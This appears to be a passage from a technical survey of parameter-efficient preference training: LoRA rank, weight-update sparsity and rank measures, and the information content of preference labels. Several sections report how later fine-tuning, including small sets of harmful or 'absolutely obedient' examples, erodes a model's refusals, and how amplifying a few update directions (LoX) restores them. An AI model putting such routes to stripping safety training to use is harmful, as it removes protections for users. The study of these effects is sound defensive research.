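When Sun and colleagues removed the KL penalty, the win rate stayed at about 48%, but by step 180 the outputs had moved about six times as far, in KL divergence, as with the standard penalty. So even an adapter as small as rank 8, applied only to the attention matrices, can change the outputs a lot.

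Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2024) ran more than 300 experiments for *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques*. After a small search, they fixed the rank at 64 for SFT and 16 for DPO. They applied the SFT adapters to two kinds of attention matrix, and the DPO adapters to those and the MLP. The study cannot show how much rank matters, because rank, method and placement all changed together and there was no full fine-tuning for comparison.

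The effect of DPO at a given rank can depend heavily on the starting model. Thakkar and colleagues applied the same rank-16 DPO to two versions of Mistral-7b, using harmlessness preferences from the BeaverTails dataset. A toxicity classifier scored the models' outputs, with higher scores for less toxic text. The version that already followed instructions improved from 1.27 to 3.52, while the base model fell from 1.26 to −3.70. The researchers suggest that the base model could not represent the reward well enough. The data mattered too, since training on a different harmlessness dataset raised the base model's score to 3.20.

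### Rank 1 in mathematics

Thinking Machines ran the best-controlled rank experiments, testing ranks from 1 to 512 and searching for the best learning rate in each condition. Their reinforcement learning experiments rewarded correct answers to math problems. They trained the base model Llama-3.1-8B rather than a Qwen model because Qwen's pretraining included data that improves math performance, which would have made it harder to tell what reinforcement learning had added. On GSM8K and the harder MATH dataset, rank 1 reached the same peak performance as full fine-tuning, within the noise of the runs.

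They then trained Qwen3-8B on a larger and harder set of problems. Training progressed almost identically at every rank and under full fine-tuning, and results were similar on competition problems that were not in the training data. With both LoRA and full fine-tuning, the models learned to write longer reasoning, backtrack from mistakes and check their work. Judging by the text they wrote, the low-rank models seem to have reached their scores in the same way as the fully fine-tuned ones.

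In supervised training, by contrast, only high-rank adapters learned as fast as full fine-tuning throughout, on two large datasets, one for following instructions and one for reasoning. Lower-rank adapters matched it at first and then learned more slowly, and the lowest ranks slowed earliest. Thinking Machines attribute the contrast to a single reward carrying much less information than a full example response. This cannot explain all of LoRA's shortcomings, because in some supervised runs with large batches (many examples per training step), LoRA fell behind full fine-tuning by the same amount at every rank.

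Hugging Face reproduced the result on math problems with a rank-1 adapter on its SmolLM3-3B. The adapter used a learning rate ten times as high as full fine-tuning did, and its average reward followed the same curve over 500 steps. This comparison covers only reward during training, not performance on new problems. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) found that rank also made little difference in a method that combines rewards with token-by-token guidance from a teacher model. The average reward on GSM8K stayed between 0.824 and 0.844 for ranks from 8 to 128.

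These experiments make it plausible that rank 1 is enough for preferences too, but there is less evidence from actual preference training. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes DPO on four models from different developers, with preferences for safety, helpfulness or both. Results at ranks 16 and 64 were roughly the same across several training orders, two values of β and three random seeds. The researchers did not have enough memory for full fine-tuning, and they did not test ranks below 16, where a difference would be most likely to appear.

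### Where low rank fails

Baseten (2025), a company that runs AI models for other businesses, found a capacity limit much like the one Thinking Machines reported. It used SFT to train models to write clinical notes. Ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind full fine-tuning at 30,000 examples, while ranks 8 and above kept up. Each example had about 5,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, so the limit could be quite different for other data.

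*Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) is a more serious counterexample. It tested SFT of Qwen3-8B on conversations that follow a multi-step procedure, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 judging the results. On insurance claims, full fine-tuning scored 4.47 for task completion, while a rank-128 adapter scored 2.10. Averaged over all the judging criteria, the adapter was 2.17 points behind full fine-tuning at rank 32 and 1.93 behind at rank 128. The gap was smaller on Zoom customer support, but raising the rank again made little difference.

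According to the title, such procedures need a high-rank update. That may be right, but the results don't look like an ordinary shortage of capacity, because the insurance dataset had only 2,700 conversations and quadrupling the adapter's parameters closed about a tenth of the gap. An unsuitable learning rate or a poor choice of matrices could produce the same pattern. If the explanation holds, low-rank training is limited when a model must learn a new sequence of steps, but that limit may not apply when the model learns to prefer one of two responses it can already write.

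### How small is rank 1?

Even when fine-tuning succeeds at rank 1, training still has a lot of freedom. A rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has 3 million parameters. With a dataset the size of the harmlessness one that Sidahmed and colleagues used, about 42,000 comparisons, that is some 70 parameters per comparison. Memorising random labels for handwritten digits took only 3.8 parameters per label. These figures are only roughly comparable because the networks and training methods are very different, but they suggest that rank 1 may be far from a tight limit on what an adapter can store.

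Rank 1 limits the geometry of the update more tightly than it limits the number of parameters, because it restricts the change in each matrix to a single direction. A rank ablation therefore supports a claim about the number of directions per matrix. A method such as the 13-parameter training of Morris and colleagues is a better way to test how few parameters are enough.

### Equal scores from different models

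Two models with the same win rate may have changed in different ways. Sun and colleagues' LoRA and fully trained models had nearly equal win rates, but they differed in accuracy when asked to write short biographies. An automatic fact-checker found support for 39.4% of the LoRA model's claims and 34.5% of the fully trained model's. The SFT model had scored 39.7%, so accuracy fell by 5.2 percentage points with full PPO and by 0.3 with LoRA. The fully trained model also wrote longer biographies, averaging 248 tokens against the LoRA model's 171. Length doesn't seem to explain the whole difference, since a LoRA model trained without the KL penalty averaged 218 tokens and still scored 38.4%. However, the LoRA and full training runs also differed in ways other than rank, so the comparison doesn't show that low rank caused the better accuracy.

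The weights can differ too. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, took models trained by each method and compared the singular vectors of their weight matrices with the originals. Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to the existing leading directions. LoRA often added what they call *intruder dimensions*, strong new directions that don't closely resemble any of the original singular vectors. Formally, a singular vector y of the fine-tuned matrix is an intruder if

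maxᵢ cos(y, xᵢ) < ε

where the xᵢ are the singular vectors of the original matrix and ε is a threshold the experimenter chooses. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. In LLaMA2-7B, intruders appeared among the ten strongest directions with adapters of rank up to at least 256. They were absent from a rank-2,048 adapter for mathematics and almost entirely absent from fully fine-tuned models.

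An intruder could combine features the model already had, because a vector can have a low cosine with every original singular vector and still be a mixture of many of them. Intruders therefore don't prove that LoRA creates new features instead of just selecting old ones.

Intruders have measurable effects. Shuttleworth and colleagues took a model with a rank-256 adapter for mathematics and reduced the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its size. Test accuracy fell by only 0.1%, while the model's "forgetting", its loss of ability to predict ordinary text, fell by a third. Much of the intruders' effect was therefore unnecessary for the task. Forgetting also depended on more than rank, since two choices of α gave the same task accuracy but very different amounts of forgetting.

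After training on one task, LoRA models usually forgot less than fully fine-tuned ones. But when the researchers trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, LoRA models lost their performance on earlier tasks faster than fully fine-tuned ones, and those with the lowest ranks lost it fastest. This could be because low-rank learning is fragile, as the shallowness reading would predict, or because the low-rank training used for each later task is more disruptive to what came before. Testing these explanations separately would require training one model with LoRA on the first task and full fine-tuning on the later ones, and another the other way around. The models in the study had also learned classification, mathematics, code or instruction following, and none had been through preference training.

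## Measurements of the update left by full fine-tuning

Adapters and random projections limit how training can change a model's weights. To see what unrestricted training does, researchers take a model after training on all its weights, subtract the weights it had before that training, and examine the difference. This often requires no new training, because many developers publish models from before and after preference training.

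### Few changed weights, nearly full rank

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares weights before and after training for ten models and seven algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DPO. In the main results, between 68.5% and 96.0% of a model's weights were unchanged. After SFT, only 6–15% were unchanged. An appendix reports 53% for one more preference-trained model, well below the range the paper usually quotes.

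DPO left 81.4% of the weights unchanged in one of the models, Tulu 3 8B from the Allen Institute for AI. Although the update was sparse, the average rank of its matrices was 99.8% of the maximum. In three other models, the average rank was between 99.2% and 99.5% of the maximum.

Sparsity and rank are separate properties. An update that changes every diagonal entry of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and nothing else alters only 0.02% of the weights, yet it has full rank. Adding the same number to every weight is a rank-1 update, even though it alters all of them.

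Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated the DPO training but froze the weights that had not changed the first time. The average score on five reasoning and knowledge tests rose from 40.3 to 41.9, so the model did not need updates to the frozen weights to do as well on those tests. None of the tests measured safety or how well people liked the responses.

DPO does not always produce sparse updates. It left only about 7% of the weights unchanged when the training responses were unlike what the model would have written itself, whereas SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91% unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that sparsity comes mainly from training on responses the model already finds likely. This fits the idea that preference training needs to change little when the base model can already produce the desired behaviour. Part of the sparsity comes from how computers store the weights.

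### What counts as unchanged

The models in this study store each weight in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding erases any change smaller than half that gap. Mukherjee and colleagues ran DPO at a learning rate of 0.0000005. The usual optimizer, Adam, moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so a weight near 0.02 would need more than 100 steps in the same direction to change its stored value. Training software usually keeps a more precise working copy of the weights, in which small steps can add up, but the published model contains the rounded weights.

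Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured this effect during reinforcement learning on mathematics. At each step, about 99% of the weights received a non-zero gradient, yet about 99% of the bfloat16 values stayed the same. They predicted from the sizes of the weights and steps alone that rounding would hide 95–98% of the changes. They also note that reinforcement learning typically needs lower learning rates than SFT to stay stable, which would make its updates look sparser.

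Mukherjee and colleagues also treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. For weights smaller than about 0.002, neighbouring bfloat16 values are closer together than that, so a stored weight could change and still count as unchanged. Their appendix gives results for a stricter tolerance:

| Model | Method | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00001 | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00000001 |
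|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Tulu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Eurus 7B | KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |

KTO is a method related to DPO that learns from individual responses labelled good or bad. The tolerance hardly matters for some models, but for Eurus it accounts for most of the difference between 4% and 28% of weights changing.

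Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, replaced the fixed tolerance with a test for any change in the stored value. By this measure, reinforcement learning left 36–92% of weights unchanged and SFT left 0.6–19%. When they raised the learning rate, the sparsity largely disappeared. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that the sparsity also disappeared in training with 32-bit numbers. Many of the "unchanged" weights therefore probably received updates too small to survive rounding. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) confirms that reinforcement learning changes fewer weights than SFT, but it uses bfloat16 and the same 0.00001 tolerance, so it doesn't test this explanation.

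Zhu and colleagues think rounding is only part of the explanation. They compared five training runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. Of the weights that changed in at least one of two runs, 55–60% changed in both, compared with 37–47% expected by chance. They then rotated the weights of certain layers without changing the model's behaviour, and the overlap in those layers fell to chance. They conclude that the structure of the pretrained model influences which weights training changes. However, the rotation also changes which individual weights are small, and small weights are the easiest to change in bfloat16, so the experiment doesn't fully separate this influence from the effect of rounding.

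Rounding can raise the rank too. If the true update were exactly rank 1, rounding each weight separately would add a small, irregular error to every entry, and the stored difference would almost certainly have full rank. A rank of 99.8% could mean that the true update has thousands of directions, or that it has a few and rounding added the rest. Telling these apart requires the sizes of the singular values, which Mukherjee and colleagues did not report.

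### Five counts for one matrix

Consider a 4,096 by 4,096 update with one singular value of 10 and 4,095 singular values of 0.1. Its numerical rank is the full 4,096. Stable rank takes their sizes into account:

stable rank = (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …) / s₁²

The squares add up to 100 + 4,095 × 0.01 = 140.95, so the stable rank is 140.95 / 100, or about 1.4. The largest direction holds 100 / 140.95, or 71%, of the squared size. Other reasonable measures give other answers for the same matrix:

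| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Numerical rank | 4,096 |
| Entropy-based rank, from the singular values | about 3,760 |
| Directions needed to hold 90% of the squared size | 2,687 |
| Entropy-based rank, from the squared singular values | about 20 |
| Stable rank | about 1.4 |

An entropy-based rank is the number of equal singular values that would be as spread out as the actual ones, when each value is taken as a share of their total. *Gradient Intrinsic Dimensionality Alignment* reports that an entropy-based measure of the gradients in full fine-tuning can reach more than 100 times the rank of a LoRA adapter. This does not necessarily contradict the experiments in which rank 1 matched full fine-tuning, because a long tail of small values can make an entropy-based measure very high, and a gradient can have many directions without the task requiring all of them.

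There is weak evidence that DPO produces updates with low stable rank. *Low Stable-Rank Structure in LoRA-DPO Adapters on Pythia 70M–1B* (Basu, 2026), an independent report, gives an average stable rank of about 3.6 for rank-128 adapters on four small models, with little difference between model sizes. Basu used one dataset and one LoRA configuration, and trained adapters rather than all the weights. Ordinary language modelling on the same data gave the same low stable rank, so the result may have little to do with preferences. Across five trained models, stable rank was also unrelated to how strongly the model favoured the preferred responses.

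None of these measures accounts for behaviour. In the worked example, the large direction might make responses longer and more polite while the 4,095 small ones determine when the model refuses. Passing a test of refusal would then take thousands of directions, even though the stable rank is 1.4. Effective rank avoids this problem by counting the directions needed to pass a particular test.

### Six directions that restore refusal

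Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, measured effective rank after preference training. They applied DPO to the base model Llama-2-7B with 65,600 preference pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. They then rebuilt the model using only the leading r directions of each matrix's update:

W_r = W_base + s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + s_r u_r v_rᵀ

The effective rank was the smallest number of directions per matrix, r, that brought the share of harmful responses within one percentage point of the fully trained model's. The test used 100 harmful requests, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The fully trained model complied with none of them, and six directions per matrix were enough to match it. The test included four and six directions but not five. Three directions were enough for a Llama model trained on 22,500 pairs and for two versions of Mistral-7B.

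The six directions that were enough to restore refusal were only a small part of the update. On average, the ten largest directions held 39% of its size, or about 15% of its squared size. Its stable rank was probably between 7 and 70, and its numerical rank was above 2,000, since even 2,000 directions did not hold all of it. The update therefore looks very different from the worked example, where one direction dominates.

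The safety test is easy to pass in some ways. The judge scored responses from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as harmful, so a bare "No" would pass. Perin and colleagues did not report whether the six-direction model was as helpful as the fully trained one. The result shows that a few directions are enough for the model to refuse obviously harmful requests, which is only part of what DPO taught it.

#### More preference data and later training

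Perin and colleagues also trained the aligned models on the GSM8K mathematics problems to see whether they would still refuse harmful requests. According to the main text, the model trained on 22,500 preference pairs then gave harmful responses to 33% of test requests, compared with 15% for the model trained on 65,600. The first figure is 53% in the appendix, and a separate comparison gives 47% and 11%. The model trained on more preference data gave fewer harmful responses in all three sets of figures, but the size of the effect is uncertain. In Mistral, however, harmful responses were more common after the larger preference dataset (22%) than after the smaller one (12%).

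These results weaken the case for treating low rank as a sign of fragility. Three of the models had an effective rank of 3, but after the same mathematics training their rates of harmful responses were 12%, 22% and about 50%, so something other than effective rank must explain the difference.

Perin and colleagues propose that later training damages safety by counteracting the leading directions of the alignment update. As evidence, they measured what share of the total change from the base model lay in those directions before and after the mathematics training. The share always fell, and it fell most in the models that lost the most safety. However, it would also fall if mathematics training left the safety directions alone and made a large change in unrelated ones, so a smaller share doesn't show that the safety update was erased.

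An intervention gives stronger evidence. Low-Rank Extrapolation, or LoX, adds an extra copy of the leading k directions to the aligned model without any further training:

W_LoX = W_base + ΔW + α(s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + s_k u_k v_kᵀ)

With k = 6 and α = 1.25, the six directions end up 2.25 times as large as DPO made them. The Llama model trained on 65,600 pairs then held up much better under several kinds of later training:

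| Later training | Harmful responses without LoX | With LoX |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 11% | 0% |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 32% | 9% |
| General instructions (Dolly) | 52% | 7% |
| 100 harmful examples | 63% | 9% |
| 10 examples that recast the model as "absolutely obedient" | 84% | 42% |

The last row averages three runs that ranged from 12% to 77% with LoX. LoX also lowered helpfulness from 2.08 to 1.79 on a five-point scale before any later training. It made Llama trained on 22,500 pairs more vulnerable to the obedience examples, raising harmful responses from 69% to 81%. In most tests, though, enlarging a six-direction update made safety considerably more durable without raising the update's rank. This suggests that how far training moves a model along a few directions can matter as much as how many directions it uses.

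### One direction in mathematical reinforcement learning

Effective rank can be even lower for mathematics. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) kept only the largest direction of each matrix's update from full reinforcement learning. Across their models, this rank-1 version averaged more than 99% of the fully trained model's reasoning performance.

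However, they had first enlarged that direction to match the size of the whole update. In a model trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, the largest direction held 19.3% of the update's size, so the enlargement made it about five times as large as training had. The experiment shows that one direction can substitute for the full update when amplified, but not that the other directions had no effect during training. Several of them also improved reasoning when Cai and colleagues added them to the base model one at a time, although less than the largest did. Many directions seem to have had overlapping effects.

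The rank-1 update seems to work by selecting among abilities the base model already has. When Cai and colleagues gave the base model the first 20 tokens of the rank-1 model's answers and let it continue, it performed nearly as well as the fully trained model. The base model could evidently solve many of the problems once it had started in the right way.

The largest direction also changed in a regular way during training. Cai and colleagues extrapolated it from the first 40% of a DAPO run, which raised the average score on six benchmarks from 46.3% to 53.3%, nearly matching the full run's 53.4%.

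DPO did not behave the same way. This table gives accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark as a percentage of the fully trained model's accuracy:

| Directions kept | DAPO | DPO | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest one | 100% | 62% | 2.5% |
| Top 1% | 100% | 72% | 3% |
| Top 10% | 100% | 75% | 4% |
| Top 50% | 100% | 88% | 12% |
| Top 90% | 100% | 93% | 47% |

The DPO training used preferences between steps in mathematical solutions, so it is the closest of the three to ordinary preference training. The base model could already solve some of the problems, so despite the 62% figure, the rank-1 version may have kept little or none of what DPO added.

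Rescaling makes the comparison between methods hard to interpret. The average DPO update was about 80 times as large as the DAPO update, and the SFT update about 1,000 times as large. Forcing that much change into one direction could damage a model regardless of how many directions its task required. The SFT result of 2.5%, which is almost total failure, suggests that this happened. Perin and colleagues kept each direction at its original size, so their effective ranks do not have this problem. "Rank-1 dominance" is well supported for reinforcement learning on mathematics, but there is little evidence that it extends to DPO.

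### Whether the small directions matter

Six directions were enough to restore refusal in Llama, but others were also relevant to safety. When Perin and colleagues doubled the top six directions and then trained the model on the obedience examples, 47% of its responses were harmful, compared with 7% when they doubled the top 100. The model didn't need directions 7 to 100 to pass the original safety test, but enlarging them helped it keep refusing under this attack. Doubling every direction left 85% of responses harmful, about the same as doubling none, and using only the top six gave the best result on the Alpaca data. Many of the smallest directions may therefore be noise, but the safety test alone is not enough to find where the useful ones end.

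Research on how networks learn gives another reason for caution. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (Gur-Ari, 2018) found that, soon after training begins, the gradient lies mostly within the few directions where the loss curves most sharply. In image classifiers, there were about as many of these "dominant" directions as image classes. This seemed to suggest that learning happens along these directions.

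One can test this by removing part of each training step. In the notation of *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025), g is the gradient, η is the learning rate, and P keeps only the part of g in the dominant directions:

Dominant directions only: θ ← θ − ηPg

All other directions: θ ← θ − η(g − Pg)

*Does SGD really happen in tiny subspaces?* reports that the loss stopped falling when training used only the dominant directions. Training without those directions worked as well as before, even though removing them took away most of each step. The loss surface can be pictured as a narrow, gently sloping valley. The ground is steepest on the walls, so most of the gradient points across the valley, but progress comes from the small part that points along the floor.

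The result depends on how the important directions are defined. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) sorts them by how strongly a small change in the starting weights affects the final weights. Training only in the large "bulk" of directions made no progress, while training in a few hundred to a thousand of the others was enough. Neither paper studied preference training or sorted directions by their size in the finished update, as Perin and colleagues did. Movements back and forth across the valley would also largely cancel out by the end of training. These experiments therefore don't contradict the low effective ranks, but they show that the largest part of a change need not be the part that matters.

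Zhu and colleagues ran a similar test on a language model. They identified the "principal" weights, which contribute most to the strongest directions of each pretrained matrix, and restricted reinforcement learning to the top half of them. This gave the worst results of any restriction they tried. Training only the non-principal and very small weights, about 70% of the total, closely followed full training. In one model trained with DPO and one trained with SimPO, a variant without a reference model, the strongest directions of the original weights hardly moved, and the changes tended to fall outside the principal weights. Preference training may therefore work mainly through parts of the network that look minor judging by the size of their weights.

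The size of an update is also a poor guide to its side effects. Shenfeld and colleagues trained many models with reinforcement learning and SFT, then measured how much earlier ability each model lost. The size of the weight change, its sparsity and the rank of the gradients did not consistently predict this forgetting. The KL divergence between the old and new models' outputs on the new task predicted it better, explaining 96% of the variation in a small image classifier and 71% in language models.

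## How much information preference labels carry

A small update may reflect how little information the training data contains more than how deep the learned behaviour is. A preference label records only a choice between two responses. If thousands of these choices fit in a small file, a small update may be able to store them all, whether the resulting behaviour is deep or superficial.

### The one-bit bound

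Take the 65,600 preference pairs on which Perin and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B. Given the two responses, a label has only two possible values, so it carries at most one bit. Now fix everything else as well: the base model, the response pairs, the training code and the random seed. Each way of labelling the dataset then leads to exactly one trained model, so the labels can select among at most 2^65,600 models. In the notation of information theory:

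I(θ′; L | T) ≤ H(L | T) ≤ 65,600 bits

Here θ′ is the trained weights, L is the labels and T is everything else. The mutual information I measures how much can be learned about the labels from the weights, and the entropy H measures how uncertain the labels were beforehand. Training on the same labels several times doesn't raise the bound.

The labels total 65,600 bits, or about 8 kilobytes. The trained weights take up more than 13 gigabytes, but anyone with the unlabelled pairs and the exact training setup could recreate the weights by adding the labels.

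The bound also applies to RLHF, where the language model may receive millions of scores. The reward model learned about people's choices only from the labels, so its scores can't contain more information about those choices than the labels did. Any other information in the scores comes from the texts and the reward model's pretraining.

A rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has 3 million parameters, or 46 per label. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured how much adapters can store by training them to memorise random tokens, which have no pattern to exploit. Rank-1 adapters on two small Qwen2.5 models stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter. At 2 bits each, 3 million parameters can store 6 million bits, about 90 times the most information the labels could contain.

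The 13 parameters that Morris and colleagues trained take up only 208 bits, or 0.3% of the maximum in the labels. The one-bit bound therefore cannot explain why so few parameters were enough. The equivalent bound for their own training data cannot explain it either. They went through 7,500 mathematics problems three times and sampled four answers per problem each time, which gives up to 90,000 bits of reward, more than 400 times what the update could hold. The improvement itself must have required very little information, given what Qwen already contained.

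### Rewards compared with example responses

Thinking Machines used a similar count to predict that a rank-1 adapter would be enough for reinforcement learning. Its mathematics experiment had about 10,000 problems with 32 sampled answers each. At one bit per answer, that is at most 320,000 bits, roughly a tenth of the adapter's parameter count.

The argument depends on how the reward enters the training step. For one sampled answer, the step is:

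G = S · A

Policy gradient methods update the model after each answer by a step S × A. S is the direction in weight space that would make the answer more likely, and A is the advantage, the answer's reward minus the average for its group. S depends only on the answer's text and the current model, so the step carries information about the reward function only through A. If A can take B different values, that is at most log₂ B bits, regardless of the answer's length or the model's size. A method that also trained the model to predict the results of its actions could learn more from each attempt.

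One bit per attempt is also a best case. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) points out that a pass-or-fail reward carries a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. At a 95% success rate, it carries 0.29 bits. If every answer in a group succeeds or every answer fails, all the advantages are zero and the group provides no training signal.

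In SFT, where every token is a target, Thinking Machines estimates that each token carries about one bit of information that the model could not already predict. If the preferred responses in the 65,600 pairs averaged 200 tokens, SFT on them would involve about 13 million bits:

| Source or store of information | Bits |
|---|---|
| 13 parameters of 16 bits each | 208 |
| 65,600 preference labels | at most 65,600 |
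| Rewards for 320,000 mathematics answers | at most 320,000 |
| Rank-1 adapter with 3 million parameters, at 2 bits each | about 6 million |
| SFT on 65,600 responses of 200 tokens | about 13 million |

The SFT figure is the amount of information a model would need to store to memorise every response word for word. Learning the general pattern takes less, but Thinking Machines does not say how much less.

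### Separating the signal from the noise

Morris and colleagues argue that most of the text a model writes during reinforcement learning is noise. All the information that would help the model improve is in the rewards, which come to at most k bits for k answers to a problem.

Second, Morris and colleagues argue that the reward separates useful features of an answer from irrelevant ones. Because the advantages average zero, the expected training step is the covariance between S and A. Suppose some answers open with a greeting, and the greeting is unrelated to correctness. Over many samples, the pushes towards and away from greetings cancel out, while the pushes towards correct working add up. In SFT nothing marks which parts of an example matter, so the model has to learn the greeting as well as the working. They suggest that this is why, with 13 parameters, SFT did so much worse than reinforcement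 learning.

That comparison changed two things at once, however. The SFT examples had a target for every token, and they were fixed texts that the model hadn't written. Zhu, Alur and Kang trained small adapters token by token on the model's own text, and the adapters did well. This suggests that the source of the text matters at least as much as the number of targets.

DPO separates signal from noise in a similar way. At the first step, when the model still equals its reference, each pair moves the weights in proportion to:

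ℓ · (β/2) · ( ∇log π(y₁ | x) − ∇log π(y₂ | x) )

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in weight space that most increases what follows it. The label ℓ is +1 if people preferred y₁ and −1 if they preferred y₂. Features the two responses share tend to cancel in the subtraction. If the labels were random, the steps would also cancel on average.

### What the bound leaves out

In the DPO gradient, the label sets only the sign. The rest, a vector with billions of entries, depends on the two texts and the current model. Each token adds a rank-one matrix to the update for each weight matrix, so a pair with several hundred tokens can produce an update whose rank is in the hundreds. A single bit can therefore determine which of two high-rank updates is applied. The one-bit bound limits how much can be learned about the labels from the weights, but not the rank of the update, and full DPO training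 produces updates of almost full rank.

The texts can also teach the model things that the labels do not. Tan and colleagues tested this by planting secret codes in training data and comparing SFT with GRPO, using the same rank-4 adapter. SFT stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes, and GRPO stored none, because a reward cannot teach an answer that the model hardly ever produces. For a code that appeared 64 times in the data, at most 10 of the GRPO model's 1,536 guesses were right.

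On three-digit addition, which the model could mostly do already, GRPO did store details of its training examples, about 57 bits across all 2,000, compared with 193 for SFT at about the same accuracy. When the model often produces the right answer, each reward reinforces the whole answer, which may contain much more than one bit.

Tan and colleagues didn't test DPO, which has features of both methods. It learns from comparisons, but its loss includes every token of the preferred response, even if the model would never have written that response. So DPO on responses from another source could teach new content, as SFT does. This may explain Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that DPO changed nearly all the weights when the training responses were unlike the model's own.

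#### Noisy labels and richer feedback

Real labels carry less than one bit about what people prefer. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, they also reflect fatigue, ambiguity, the rater's expertise and disagreement about values, and they are least reliable when the two responses are similar. If a label is wrong with probability p, and either response was equally likely to be the better one, the label's information about the true preference is:

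1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The fully trained harmlessness reward model of Sidahmed and colleagues predicted 76.6% of labels correctly. If all its errors came from label noise, each label would carry about 0.2 bits of information about preferences, and 65,600 labels would carry less than 2 kilobytes. But noise doesn't reduce the amount a model can memorise, because storing even random labels takes a full bit each, although they carry no information about preferences.

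Other kinds of feedback carry more information than preference labels. A process reward scores each step of a solution, so a ten-step solution receives ten scores. An AI-written critique of 100 tokens could carry around 100 bits, at one bit per token. In on-policy distillation, the model writes a response and a teacher model grades every token.

### Does a denser reward need a higher rank?

If the amount of information in the signal determines how large an adapter must be, denser rewards should need higher ranks. Gernitis (2026), in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a student project at Stanford, tested this directly. Gernitis trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics with GRPO and changed only the reward: one per answer, one per reasoning step, or one per token from a larger teacher. Each reward had three runs at every rank and three with full fine-tuning, 54 in total.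 Before training, the model solved 37.5% of the test problems. Afterwards the averages were:

| Training | One reward per answer | One per step (best point) | One per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 55.0% | 46.7% | 42.7% |
| Rank 4 | 46.7% | 50.0% | 40.7% |
| Rank 16 | 52.7% | 45.7% | 45.0% |
| Rank 64 | 53.7% | 48.3% | 44.0% |
| Rank 256 | 54.7% | 51.0% | 43.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 55.3% | 48.3% | 42.0% |

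Denser rewards did not require a higher rank. The middle column shows the best score during training because the models later learned to write more and more reasoning steps without giving an answer, and their scores fell to about zero. The test had only 100 problems, so differences of about five points could be noise, and the per-token reward improved accuracy by little more than that.

The runs were too short to test the capacity argument, although Gernitis concludes that the results falsify it. Each run used 1,600 answers of at most 1,536 tokens, so even the densest reward supplied no more than about 2.5 million bits at one bit per token. A rank-1 adapter for a model of similar size has about 1.15 million parameters, which can store at least 2.3 million bits according to Tan and colleagues' measurements. Rank 1 should therefore have had roughly enough capacity in every condition. A decisive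 test would need a reward signal with many times more information than the smallest adapter could store.

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) reports a larger run in which a rank-32 adapter trailed full fine-tuning by 13% on a mathematics benchmark after SFT on 400,000 prompts. The gap fell to 6% after a further stage of on-policy distillation. Both stages gave feedback on every token, so the density of feedback alone cannot explain the smaller gap. The second stage also used fewer prompts, which may have contributed. The lab also distilled a model trained by reinforcement learning back into its own base model. Distillation, which gives a denser signal, matched the teacher in under 10 steps, while reinforcement learning had taken 70.

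#### Who wrote the text

Measurements of finished updates also suggest that density is not the main factor. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates*, compared three ways of fully training the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The teacher for SFT and distillation was the model that reinforcement learning had produced:

| Training | Text written by | Feedback | Stable rank | Size relative to original weights |
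|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Teacher | Every token | 46.5 | 0.83% |
| Reinforcement learning | Model itself | Once per answer | 16.1 | 0.07% |
| On-policy distillation | Model itself | Every token | 9.2 | 0.05% |

The two methods with feedback on every token are at opposite ends of the table, and they differ in who wrote the text. A second comparison with a different teacher gave the same order of stable ranks. *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) likewise found that distillation settled into a few directions early and stayed there, while SFT kept spreading into new ones. According to that paper, the small size of the update doesn't explain the pattern.

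These results show that counting targets is a poor way to estimate information, but they do not refute the information argument. When a model writes its own text, a good teacher will probably agree with most of the tokens, and feedback the model could have predicted carries few bits. The number of targets matters less than how far the desired behaviour is from what the model already does.

### Few bits and large effects

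Preference labels can change a model's behaviour a lot even if they carry little information. If a model can already refuse dangerous requests or comply with them, one bit is enough to specify which it should do. Finding the right change to the weights may take many examples, but that change can affect every conversation the model has.

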